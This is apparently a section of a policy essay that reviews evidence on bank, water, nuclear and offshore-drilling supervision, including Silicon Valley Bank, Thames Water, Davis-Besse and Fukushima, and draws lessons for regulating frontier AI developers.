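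Public officials' judgements can also depend on whom they work for. At many American banks, federal and state examiners take turns on a timetable fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who later reversed some of these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Because the examiners rotated on a fixed timetable, the banks' condition cannot explain the difference. Banks also reported lower-quality loans and other assets when federal examiners were in charge.

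The banks that state examiners had treated most leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which is some evidence that tougher examiners were also more accurate. This part of the evidence is weaker because a struggling local economy could both make state officials lenient and push banks towards failure.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the leniency to state officials' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staffing and funding. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. An official who goes easy on a bank to protect local borrowers may be mistaken, but she may also be sincerely trying to serve the public.

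### Few firms and rare disasters

Injuries and pollution are common enough to count, and researchers had hundreds of similar firms to compare. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the harms people fear most from them have not happened yet. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and good oversight would halve that chance. The chance of no disaster in ten years would be 61% without oversight and 78% with it. A decade without a disaster would be likely either way, so it would not show whether oversight had worked.

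The thrift study partly avoided this problem by measuring risky lending as well as failures, which it could do because the dangerous assets were already known. An older rule had required thrifts to hold capital worth 3% of an ordinary home loan but 7% or 8% of loans for commercial property and development. Kandrac and Schlusche could also check whether the risky assets were linked to failure, because about a quarter of the thrifts outside the region eventually failed. Among those outside the region, thrifts with more of the risky assets failed more often.

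An AI regulator could measure conduct in a similar way, by recording whether developers run the safety tests they promised, how well they protect their models from theft, and how quickly they fix known faults. If these measures improved after supervision began, and improved less at unsupervised developers, that would be decent evidence that supervision changes behaviour. It would not show that the chance of a disaster had fallen, because there is no history of AI disasters to check the measures against.

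The regulator would also have to be careful about whose figures it used. Thrifts' reported capital rose while their real capital shrank, and Gujarat's auditors reported dirty plants as just within the pollution limit. A developer's own safety scores might likewise improve without its models becoming safer. In Gujarat, the remedy was to have someone independent repeat a random sample of the measurements. That does not require hundreds of firms, and it could work with five developers if the regulator had enough access to their models to rerun the tests.

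There is less evidence about laws that only require firms to publish information. Hirtle and Kovner surveyed research on bank supervision and concluded that disclosure gives investors useful information, but that its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in supervision and regulation.

Voluntary schemes can also look effective because the firms that join were already safer. Levine told Congress that members of a voluntary federal safety programme had injury rates far below their industries' averages, but a below-average rate was a condition of joining. Similarly, if only careful developers applied for an AI safety certificate, its holders could have excellent records even if the scheme had changed nothing.

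Regulators would also use their discretion differently with so few firms. The board in Gujarat gained a great deal by choosing the right plants to inspect out of thousands, but a regulator with five developers can visit all of them. Its officials would instead have to choose which models, teams and safeguards to examine inside each company, and none of these studies measured how well supervisors make such choices.

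Most of the firms in these studies were also too small to overwhelm a regulator. The plants in Gujarat's audit trial had each reported less than about $2 million in capital investment. The best evidence on large, well-resourced firms comes from Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser's work on leading banks, though its design is weaker than that of the randomised trials. Its results are encouraging because these banks could afford good lawyers and lobbyists, yet still seem to have taken less risk when supervisors spent more time on them.

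The thrifts were small too, but they had a strong lobby. After the Great Depression, their trade association complained that examiners had too much freedom in judging whether a thrift was sound. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's 2017 draft, the association's pressure led to the system in which examiners checked the books but could not order a thrift to correct anything. This looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the industry had made its oversight worse, yet losing that oversight still cost the public billions of dollars.

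## What does the record of bank supervision show?

The thrifts that lost their supervisors in 1983 were small. The largest American banks are more like frontier AI developers, because they are few and very rich, and outsiders cannot easily judge their risks. Officials watch these banks more closely than almost any other private firms. Supervisors keep most of this work confidential, but investigators examined it after the 2008 financial crisis and again after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023.

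### How officials supervise a large bank

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks and shares supervision of the banks themselves with other agencies. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) described how the Federal Reserve's New York arm, where they all worked, did this work. They aimed to explain the system, not to judge whether it was effective.

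In 2014 the New York Fed had a team of 8 to 21 people for each of the largest firms it supervised. A senior officer led the team and dealt directly with the firm's chief executive and board. Another 2 to 18 specialists covered particular risks, such as borrowers defaulting or the firm running short of cash. Nobody could normally stay with one firm for more than five years, partly to keep them from adopting its outlook. Teams had once spent about 90% of their hours in the bank's offices, but by 2014 they spent about 55% there. The New York Fed was bringing them back to its own building because it thought this would make them more independent and help them share what they learned.

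The team could ask for any report or data the firm produced. It received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, far more than it could study in detail, so it looked mainly for changes. Members also asked several managers the same question, because conflicting answers could signal trouble.

If something looked wrong, the team could investigate informally or open an examination. In an examination, it told the bank what it wanted to review, tested some transactions, discussed the results with managers and sent a written report. According to the GAO, Congress's audit agency, officials also monitor banks from their own offices between on-site examinations. The Federal Reserve holds each bank responsible for finding and managing its own risks, and much of the supervisors' work is assessing how well it does so. They also judge for themselves whether the bank has enough capital and enough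 liquidity, meaning cash and assets it can quickly sell.

Each year the team proposed a confidential rating, which a committee of senior officials had to approve. A poor rating could stop a bank from merging or opening branches. Supervisors also sent the bank written findings, each describing a fault and setting a deadline for fixing it. Ordinary findings are called "matters requiring attention", and urgent ones "matters requiring immediate attention". If the bank did too little, supervisors could move on to a confidential agreement that might restrict its business, and then to public orders and fines. In the most serious cases, they could limit a bank's growth, as the Federal Reserve did to Wells Fargo in 2018.

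Supervisors rarely went beyond issuing findings. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed sent its largest firms about 1,340 ordinary findings and 160 urgent ones but took only about 40 stronger actions, according to Eisenbach and colleagues. About half of the ordinary findings were still open at the end of that period, and banks had taken an average of 1.4 years to resolve the others. The low number of stronger actions could mean either that banks usually respond to private criticism or that supervisors seldom insist on changes.

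### Before 2008

Until it reorganised in 2011, the New York Fed largely assessed banks individually. A team followed each bank, while risk specialists moved between banks on short projects. Fewer than 5% of the specialists spent at least two-thirds of their time on one firm, compared with more than 30% after the reorganisation. The teams also concentrated more on a bank's internal controls than on how it made money.

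This made it hard to spot a danger that many banks shared. Before the crisis, banks held top-rated securities built from home loans, some of them guaranteed by specialist insurers. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains that the rules required very little capital against these securities. But some of the insurers did little other business, so when the housing market collapsed, the loans and the guarantees failed together. An examiner looking at one bank would have seen top-rated assets backed by an insurer.

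The New York Fed's own 2009 review, known as the Beim report, also blamed its supervisors' attitudes. According to a later summary of the report, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, supervisors deferred to banks in profitable times and a culture of consensus delayed action. The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, was harsher. It concluded in January 2011 that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it, and cited the New York Fed's failure to restrain Citigroup as one example.

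Officials did foresee one danger. In January 2006 the federal banking agencies proposed guidance to curb lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and so did members of Congress from both parties, who complained at a hearing that September that the guidance would harm growth. Over the next few years more than 500 banks failed, many of them after heavy losses on commercial property. In 2009 the chief examiner at one of the agencies told the New York Times that it is hard to tell people to stop lending at the height of a boom.

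The record before 2008 is mixed on whether regulators knew in time, could act and did act. They knew about the danger in commercial property but largely missed it in home-loan securities. They had the legal power to act, because Congress had authorized them in 1966 to order banks to stop unsafe practices. In practice, though, an examiner who objected to top-rated securities would have contradicted the agencies' own capital rules. Tarullo writes that most observers mainly blame outdated rules, along with the banks' own poor risk management. Examiners' deference to banks made things worse, but more assertive examiners would still have been enforcing rules that treated some very risky assets as safe.

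### Capital rules, stress tests and the pandemic

After the crisis, Congress and the agencies made the rules much stricter, especially for the largest banks. These banks must now hold more capital relative to their risks and enough liquid assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. They must also plan for their own orderly failure.

The Federal Reserve also began running yearly stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, the legal minimum is $5 billion, and the recession would cost it $6 billion. The bank has twice the capital it needs today, but it fails the test because it would end the recession with $4 billion. In the version Eisenbach and colleagues describe, which covered 33 firms in 2016, the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's capital plan and so restrict its dividends and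 share buybacks. Officials did not have to wait for a real loss or show that the bank had broken a rule.

The tests compared many banks at once, which supervisors had seldom done before. The Federal Reserve says its own evaluation after the crisis contributed to fundamental changes in how it oversees the largest firms. It set up a committee for these firms that included economists and financial market specialists as well as supervisors. Tarullo thinks the committee was better placed to notice new risks, partly because examiners could raise a worry informally before saying anything to the bank. But some participants told him that it had become rigid even before the recent cuts to supervision.

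The pandemic of 2020 was the first severe shock after these reforms. Much of the economy shut down, yet no large American bank failed, and that summer the Federal Reserve used its powers to limit large banks' dividends and buybacks. Stronger banks and stricter supervisors should achieve this, but Congress also gave households and businesses enormous financial aid, and the Federal Reserve lent heavily to keep markets working, so many borrowers who would have defaulted kept paying. No one can say how the same banks would have fared without that help, and separating the effect of supervision from that of the capital rules is harder still.

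Rules alone are not enough, because banks adjust their business to avoid them. Tarullo gives the example of an early international rule that required banks to hold capital against promises to lend for more than a year, but not against promises of a year or less. Banks responded by making many promises that lasted just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the New York Fed noticed and reported it. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though, until shortly before, it had reported far more capital than the rules required.

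### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Federal insurance left 94% of its deposits uncovered, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of that money into long-term, government-backed bonds. These were very unlikely to default, but their average duration was 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6%.

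Interest rates then rose quickly in 2022. At the end of that year SVB reported equity of $15 billion, but Tarullo notes that at market prices it was minus $3 billion. The rules allowed SVB to leave losses on its bonds out of its capital as long as it did not sell the bonds.

The *Executive Summary* and the supervision chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review show what Fed officials did as the danger grew.

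| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Supervisors rate SVB's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong every year |
| November 2021 | A new team, formed because SVB has outgrown its old category, issues six findings on liquidity |
| May 2022 | The team issues three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | SVB fails its own liquidity stress test |
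| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade SVB for the first time since 2017 and plan an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | They issue a finding on SVB's unreliable modelling of interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | The team warns senior officials that liquidity would be SVB's greatest weakness in a recession |
| February 2023 | Staff name SVB in a briefing to the Federal Reserve's Board on banks exposed to rising rates |
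| 10 March 2023 | SVB fails while officials are still drafting the agreement |

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, but few concerned what brought it down. The Federal Reserve lists 15 about computer systems, data or outside suppliers, six about liquidity, and only one about interest-rate risk. In 2020 and 2021, examiners had noticed weaknesses in how SVB handled interest-rate risk but raised them only as informal advice.

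SVB's managers gave supervisors other reasons to worry. In April 2022, when the bank was over its own limit for interest-rate risk, they changed the assumptions in the model instead of reducing the risk. Tarullo writes that "a redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine". When SVB failed its liquidity test in July, supervisors appear to have accepted its argument that the shortfall was merely "operational". According to the Federal Reserve's review, the shortfall broke the rules and should have led to an urgent finding.

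The review gives several reasons for the delay. In late 2021 the new team considered a downgrade, but officials decided they lacked the evidence to overturn a satisfactory rating their colleagues had given only months before. Staff in San Francisco, who supervised SVB, usually sought agreement from staff in Washington before changing a rating. They also told the reviewers that leaders had pressed them since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before criticising them. In 2021 they told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

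Scheduled supervision hours for SVB also fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. Congress loosened the law for mid-sized banks in 2018, and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules loosened requirements further. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to address the shortfall. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, added that the old supervisory team had not adapted as SVB grew and that the handover to the new team had gone badly.

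On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008. When the run on SVB began, officials had been working on the enforcement agreement for more than seven months.

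SVB's supervisors therefore knew in time that its management and liquidity planning were poor, although they did not see how dangerous its bonds and uninsured deposits could be together. They had the legal power to act, though staff in Washington had to approve any enforcement action against a bank of this size. They did not use that power soon enough. Supervisors issued the liquidity findings in November 2021, four months before the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates. At that point, SVB could still have sold its long-term bonds at a much smaller loss.

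Failure to act on known problems can be a sign of capture, but the evidence for capture is weak in this case. The review found no unethical behaviour by supervisors, though the Federal Reserve was judging its own staff. The pressure on supervisors to go easy on banks came from a 2018 law and from the official in charge of supervision, a presidential appointee. If bank lobbying led to that pressure, the capture happened in Congress or among the agency's leaders, but the review does not establish that lobbying did so.

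### Is bank supervision fit for purpose?

Tarullo oversaw bank regulation as a Federal Reserve governor after the 2008 crisis. In July 2026 he concluded that supervision does real good but will probably still fail from time to time, even under leaders who want it to be strict.

He argues that in good times almost nobody wants banks to lend less. A bank that thinks an examiner has been too strict can complain to the agency or to a friendly member of Congress. But outsiders can't tell when an examiner has missed a flaw in a bank's risk model, and the flaw may do no damage until a market falls years later. Officials therefore hear far more about being too strict than about being too lax.

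Large banks have also grown faster than the staff who supervise them. The assets of the five largest bank holding companies rose from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022. Tarullo thinks it very unlikely that the average supervisor at a large bank has the expertise to find risks that the rules miss.

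His most original argument is that leaders who want tougher supervision can end up with longer checklists and less of the independent judgement they need from examiners. Leaders cannot watch every examiner, so they set priorities in a list and add an item for each new worry. An examiner who works through the whole list has done what her superiors asked and has a defence if the bank later fails. If she neglects part of it to follow a hunch, she may annoy her superiors, and if they refuse to back her, the bank may stop taking her seriously.

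This explanation fits SVB, where supervisors made many findings but did little to follow up. Tarullo admits, however, that his evidence on examiners' motives comes from "decidedly unscientific" conversations. Supervisors told him that the failure of a bank they oversaw always seemed unlikely and far off, while ignoring their leaders' priorities would hurt their careers immediately. He is less convinced that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired, since banks have good reason to want rigorous people.

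Tarullo also warns against reading too much into the failures, because the public learns almost nothing about the banks whose problems supervisors fixed. He still finds it significant that three of the 30 largest American banks failed within a few weeks in 2023. But these failures are not three independent pieces of evidence, because by his own account the third bank, First Republic, might well have survived if the failures of SVB and Signature Bank had not frightened its depositors.

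He rejects replacing supervisors with much higher capital requirements because he thinks these would either sharply reduce lending or push it towards less regulated firms. He thinks the most promising remedy is an AI system that would search banks' data for signs of trouble. Supervisors would have to report what they did about each warning. This reporting may matter more than the AI, because a Federal Reserve model had already pointed to a possible liquidity problem at SVB and nobody followed up.

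Banks draw a different lesson. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest banks, argued in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had drifted from its core task and become "examination-as-management consulting". He wanted examiners to concentrate on the kinds of financial risk that caused SVB to fail, and thought tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough.

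There is good evidence for part of this. Tarullo agrees that SVB's supervisors looked almost entirely at its process for managing liquidity and hardly at its actual liquidity, and that checklists can lead examiners to make needless demands. But SVB's poor processes were also an early warning. Examiners correctly criticised its board and risk management while its reported capital still looked healthy.

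### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The banks have since got much of what they asked for. In 2025 the Federal Reserve told its supervisors to focus on "material financial risks" and pay less attention to process and documentation. Two other federal agencies proposed to define an unsafe practice, in most cases, as one likely to materially harm a bank's finances. As of October 2025, the Federal Reserve also planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. Tarullo accepts that examiners sometimes overreached, but calls the new focus "badly misguided".

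Some of the changes go against lessons from earlier failures. Since April 2026, supervisors have needed specific approval for any examination that compares several banks, although examining banks one at a time was one of the weaknesses of supervision before 2008. The Federal Reserve has also released its stress-test model and scenarios, which lets banks see the test in advance.

Under the Federal Reserve's new rating system, a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient, as long as its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. Supervisors gave SVB that combination of ratings in August 2022. Under the old system, the deficient rating created a presumption of enforcement action, and SVB lost its "well managed" status, which it would have kept under the new system.

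It is too early to measure the effects of these changes. The thrifts in the Dallas region took more risk after losing nearly all their supervisors, but that is weak evidence about the effect of losing 30%. Banks may become safer in some ways if examiners spend less time on paperwork and more on bonds and deposits. If supervisors are now missing serious risks, the public will probably not find out until the next sharp fall in a market.

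## What does the record in water, nuclear power and offshore drilling show?

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had most of the facts they needed but acted too slowly. Regulators of water, nuclear and oil companies have often lacked the facts, because the companies run the equipment and take many of the measurements. Failures at these companies harm the public by polluting rivers, forcing towns to evacuate or spoiling coasts. Regulation has failed seriously in English water, Japanese nuclear power and American offshore drilling. America's nuclear regulator has a better record, though a plant it oversaw came close to disaster in 2002.

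### English water companies and their regulators

The government privatised water in England and Wales in 1989. Households cannot choose their supplier, so the regulator Ofwat limits what companies may charge. The Environment Agency polices pollution in England, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate oversees tap water quality.

Ofwat sets the limits every five years in a price review. Each company submits a business plan, and Ofwat decides how much the company should need to spend and what return its investors should earn. Suppose a company asks for £5 billion and Ofwat allows £4.5 billion. If the company spends only £4.3 billion, it keeps part of the £200 million it saved. This rewards companies for being efficient, but also for replacing fewer pipes, and Ofwat did not have reliable information about the pipes' condition.

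In 2024 ministers asked Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to lead the Independent Water Commission, a review of the industry. Its *Summary Report* explains how these problems could build up. Companies could use money saved on maintenance for other purposes or pay it out as dividends. Because Ofwat based new allowances partly on past spending, neglect in one period could make the next period's allowance too small. Ofwat also rewarded plans that matched its expectations, so companies had a reason not to admit how much maintenance they needed.

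The Commission concluded that Ofwat relied too heavily on economic models and comparisons between companies, and knew too little about each company. Some of its evidence came from the companies, which would gain from higher allowances. But a House of Lords committee had also criticised Ofwat in 2023 for keeping bills low at the expense of investment. Pressure for low bills comes mainly from customers and politicians, so this criticism does not suggest that the companies had captured Ofwat.

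The Environment Agency's main weakness was that it depended on water companies' own data. Under a system called operator self-monitoring, companies sample the water leaving their treatment works and send the results to the agency. In 2019 Ofwat found that Southern Water had deliberately misreported its results for years. Staff had stopped the flow at some works, sometimes by taking sewage away in tankers, so that nobody could take a sample.

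Officials also knew little about storm overflows, the pipes that release untreated sewage when rain fills the sewers. Only 7% of England's overflows had monitors in 2010, but all did by the end of 2023. The new monitors showed how often companies were using the overflows, as the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025) recounts. In December 2024 the Office for Environmental Protection, which watches over public bodies, concluded that the environment ministry, the Environment Agency and Ofwat had all broken the law in how they regulated overflows.

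A lack of money was part of the problem. The agency's government grant for environmental protection fell by about two-thirds in the decade to 2020. The Commission wants the industry to pay the full cost of its regulation and the regulator to be exempt from public-sector pay limits so that it can recruit engineers.

Regulation achieved a good deal where the law set clear limits and someone measured the results. Between 1995 and 2020, the ammonia that sewage works released into rivers fell by an estimated 80%, and the phosphorus by 68%. The share of England's bathing waters that met minimum standards rose from 46% in 1995 to 91.8% in 2024.

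Drinking water is a useful comparison because the same companies supply it under a different regulator, the Drinking Water Inspectorate. England's tap water is among the safest in the world, and *Reforming the water sector* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, describes it as one of the few parts of the system that works relatively well. Yet here too the companies take most of the samples, and the Inspectorate cannot fine them directly. Self-monitoring can therefore work if an expert regulator checks it against precise standards. The companies may also take more care over tap water because customers notice bad water more quickly than a polluted river.

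### Thames Water

Price reviews also gave companies a reason to borrow. Suppose a company has £10 billion of assets, and Ofwat sets bills assuming that the company owes £6 billion at 4% interest and has £4 billion of shareholders' money earning 8%. It pays £240 million in interest, which leaves £320 million for the shareholders. If the company borrows another £2 billion and pays it to them, interest rises to £320 million. The shareholders now receive only £240 million, but they have just £2 billion in the company, so their return rises from 8% to 12%. The company is also more fragile, because overspending by £300 million in a year would now leave it with a £60 million loss instead of a £20 million profit.

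Thames Water serves about 16 million people. A group led by the Australian bank Macquarie controlled it from 2006 to 2017, and in that time its debt roughly tripled to more than £10 billion. Ofwat could see the debt in the company's accounts, but for years it treated borrowing as a matter for the owners. It also had no direct power to approve or block a buyer. It gained the power to stop dividends that put companies' finances at risk only in 2023, when it changed their licences.

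Thames owed £19.81 billion at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026). On 1 December its main lenders offered to put in £3.5 billion of new equity and write off £6.4 billion of debt. Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) reports that the government would get a "golden share" with a veto over matters such as who controls the company. Thames has recommended the offer to Ofwat. The lenders have also agreed to let Thames repay its 2027 debts in March 2028, and a court will consider that agreement on 13 January, according to Wraight's *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn* (2026).

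The alternative is special administration, in which a court appoints someone to run the company and keep the water flowing while its finances are sorted out. This is the strongest threat available, because nobody can shut down a water company the way they might an unsafe factory. MPs on the committee want any company that refuses to change to face a real threat of special administration. By early December the government had not used it on Thames.

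### The slow replacement of Ofwat

The Commission recommended merging Ofwat, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water staff of two environmental agencies into a single regulator for England. It also wanted more supervision of the kind banks receive, in which teams that included engineers and financial experts would get to know each company and step in before problems grew. The regulator would gain the power to block new owners and give orders to parent companies. The Commission did not think ownership was the main influence on how well companies performed.

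The environment secretary agreed to abolish Ofwat on 21 July 2025, the day the report came out (the law firm CMS, in *A change in course for the water industry*). The government published its plans for a replacement in January 2026, but in November the water minister said that the bill would come the following year (Hardy (2026), in *Regional water councils*). Ofwat is therefore still in charge and has to judge the Thames rescue even though it is due to be abolished. The committee of MPs wants the new framework in place by 2030. It supports a single regulator only tentatively, because it worries that officials who work closely with companies could fall under their influence.

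Meanwhile, the nine large water companies' combined Environment Agency rating fell to 16 stars out of a possible 36 for 2025, the lowest total since ratings began in 2011. The figures come from *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, a press release from the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party. The agency has tightened its standards since 2011, so the totals are not strictly comparable.

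### America's resident nuclear inspectors

Writers on AI policy often draw lessons from nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. Critics think the two technologies differ too much for the comparison to help.

A single US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the NRC stationed resident inspectors at every plant. Each plant normally has at least two, who work there full time and usually have to move on within seven years.

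Federal rules give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of the plant's regular employees. The company must provide an office and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors watch the control room, attend planning meetings, walk through the plant and read workers' fault logs. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine particular systems. Most of the NRC's budget comes from fees that the plants must pay by law.

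The NRC can also close a plant. In March 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held in the water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC later estimated that there had been about a 6 in 1,000 chance of damage to the reactor core in the preceding year.

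One earlier warning was that rust and boric acid clogged filters so quickly that workers were changing them every day or two. Another came in 2000, when the company photographed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. The resident inspectors received a report on the deposits but did not see how serious they were. Nobody could examine the lid while the reactor was running, and the company had put off cutting larger openings that would have made it easier to inspect and clean.

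In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor the following March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general found that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced the decision, and that officials had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting. In 2006 the plant's operator accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

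Davis-Besse meets part of the test of whether a regulator knew in time, could act and did act. The NRC did not know about the hole, partly because the company misled it, but it knew enough to ask for an inspection and had the power to require one. It compromised to spare the company expense, which looks like deference, although officials also had to weigh a definite cost against a danger they could not yet prove.

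No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Unplanned shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from several per reactor per year in the early 1980s to fewer than one. Resident inspectors probably deserve some of the credit, but so do better equipment, the industry's own peer-review body and the companies' financial interests, since a plant earns nothing while it is shut down. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved, when plants passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that depended more directly on selling electricity.

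### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. An inquiry set up by Japan's parliament reported the next year that the disaster was "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and staff moved between the two. The inquiry found that by 2006 both the agency and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but the agency never made TEPCO prepare for one. In the early 1990s, officials considering whether plants should plan for a long blackout had asked the power companies to help write the case for leaving the rules unchanged.

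TEPCO also withheld information. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres, far above the 10-metre ground level around the reactors, but the company did not give the agency that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. TEPCO's secrecy does not excuse the agency, which already knew enough in 2006 to demand better defences. The evidence for capture is stronger here than in most of the other cases because the inquiry showed both what officials knew and how the companies had shaped the rules.

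Japan also had inspectors based at its nuclear plants. The law fixed much of what they inspected and when, so they had less freedom than American inspectors to follow up on their suspicions. The inspectors at Fukushima left the site as the accident worsened. Since 2020, Japanese inspectors have had much the same freedom as American ones to go where they like and see what they ask for.

A company could still do better than its regulator required. The Onagawa plant, owned by a different company, was closer to the earthquake and also faced a huge tsunami, but it shut down safely. Its builders had put it on higher ground decades earlier.

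In 2012 Japan created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority and gave it clear power to apply new standards to old plants. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building at Tsuruga.

### Is American nuclear regulation too strict?

Many critics say that the NRC, unlike Japan's old regulator, is too cautious. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for design approval. An agency responsible only for safety takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for cheap, clean electricity, so it has little reason to ask whether an extra precaution is worth the cost.

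Losing nuclear power can itself kill people or damage their health. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, closed two nuclear plants amid safety concerns. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, air pollution rose near them, and babies born in the worst-affected places weighed less.

This evidence shows that closing or blocking plants does harm, but it doesn't show how much of that harm comes from unnecessary rules. The Tennessee plants had real safety problems. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost more than twice the original estimate and opened about seven years late, largely because of unfinished designs, inexperienced suppliers and the main contractor's bankruptcy. Politicians have nonetheless accepted much of the critics' case. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily,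 and in 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

The NRC may well have been too strict with proposed reactors and too lenient with Davis-Besse. Closing a working reactor costs its owner money every day, while delaying an unbuilt one seems to do the public no harm.

### The agency that sold the leases

Before 2010, a single American agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated drilling safety. It typically brought in more than $10 billion a year in the late 2000s, making it one of the government's largest sources of revenue other than taxes. A strict safety decision could delay drilling and so reduce the revenue by which politicians judged the agency.

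On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days. A commission appointed by President Obama concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the work of the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, and that the agency's budget and expertise had not kept up as companies drilled in deeper water.

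The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 installations in the Gulf, and almost half of the inspectors who answered an official survey said they had not had enough training. An inspector visited the Deepwater Horizon on 1 April and recorded no violations. Officials approved BP's plan for temporarily closing the well on 16 April, the day they received it. The agency's rules did not require the pressure test that the crew later misread, so an inspection for compliance would have missed one of the main dangers.

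The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff at one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from companies. One inspector had checked a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there, and found nothing wrong. Even without this misconduct, there would have been too few inspectors, and the rules they enforced would have been weak.

After the spill, the government moved revenue collection to a separate office in 2010, and a year later it divided leasing and safety between two new bureaus. It also required companies to adopt formal safety-management systems. The old agency had left these voluntary for years after the industry objected to a requirement. The number of inspectors grew by more than half, but in 2016 the GAO found that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement. There has been no comparable blowout since, though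 such disasters were already rare.

Britain had made a similar split much earlier, moving offshore safety from its energy department to the national workplace safety regulator after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The presidential commission reported that from 2004 to 2009 the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. This suggests that regulators can make a large difference even to very rich firms. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the split, because British and Norwegian regulators also make companies justify their own safety plans, and working conditions differ.

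### What separates the better outcomes from the worse

| Regulator | Access | Mandate | Funding | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofwat and the Environment Agency | Mostly company data | Ofwat has five main duties, with no ranking | Agency's grant fell sharply | Cannot cut off an essential service |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Full-time inspectors with free access | Safety | Mostly compulsory fees | Yes, and has used it |
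| Japan's nuclear regulator before 2012 | Inspectors on site, with narrower scope | Part of a ministry promoting nuclear power | Ministry budget | Weak powers to impose new standards on old plants |
| US offshore agency before 2010 | Visits by too few inspectors | Revenue, leasing and safety | Did not keep up with drilling | Yes |

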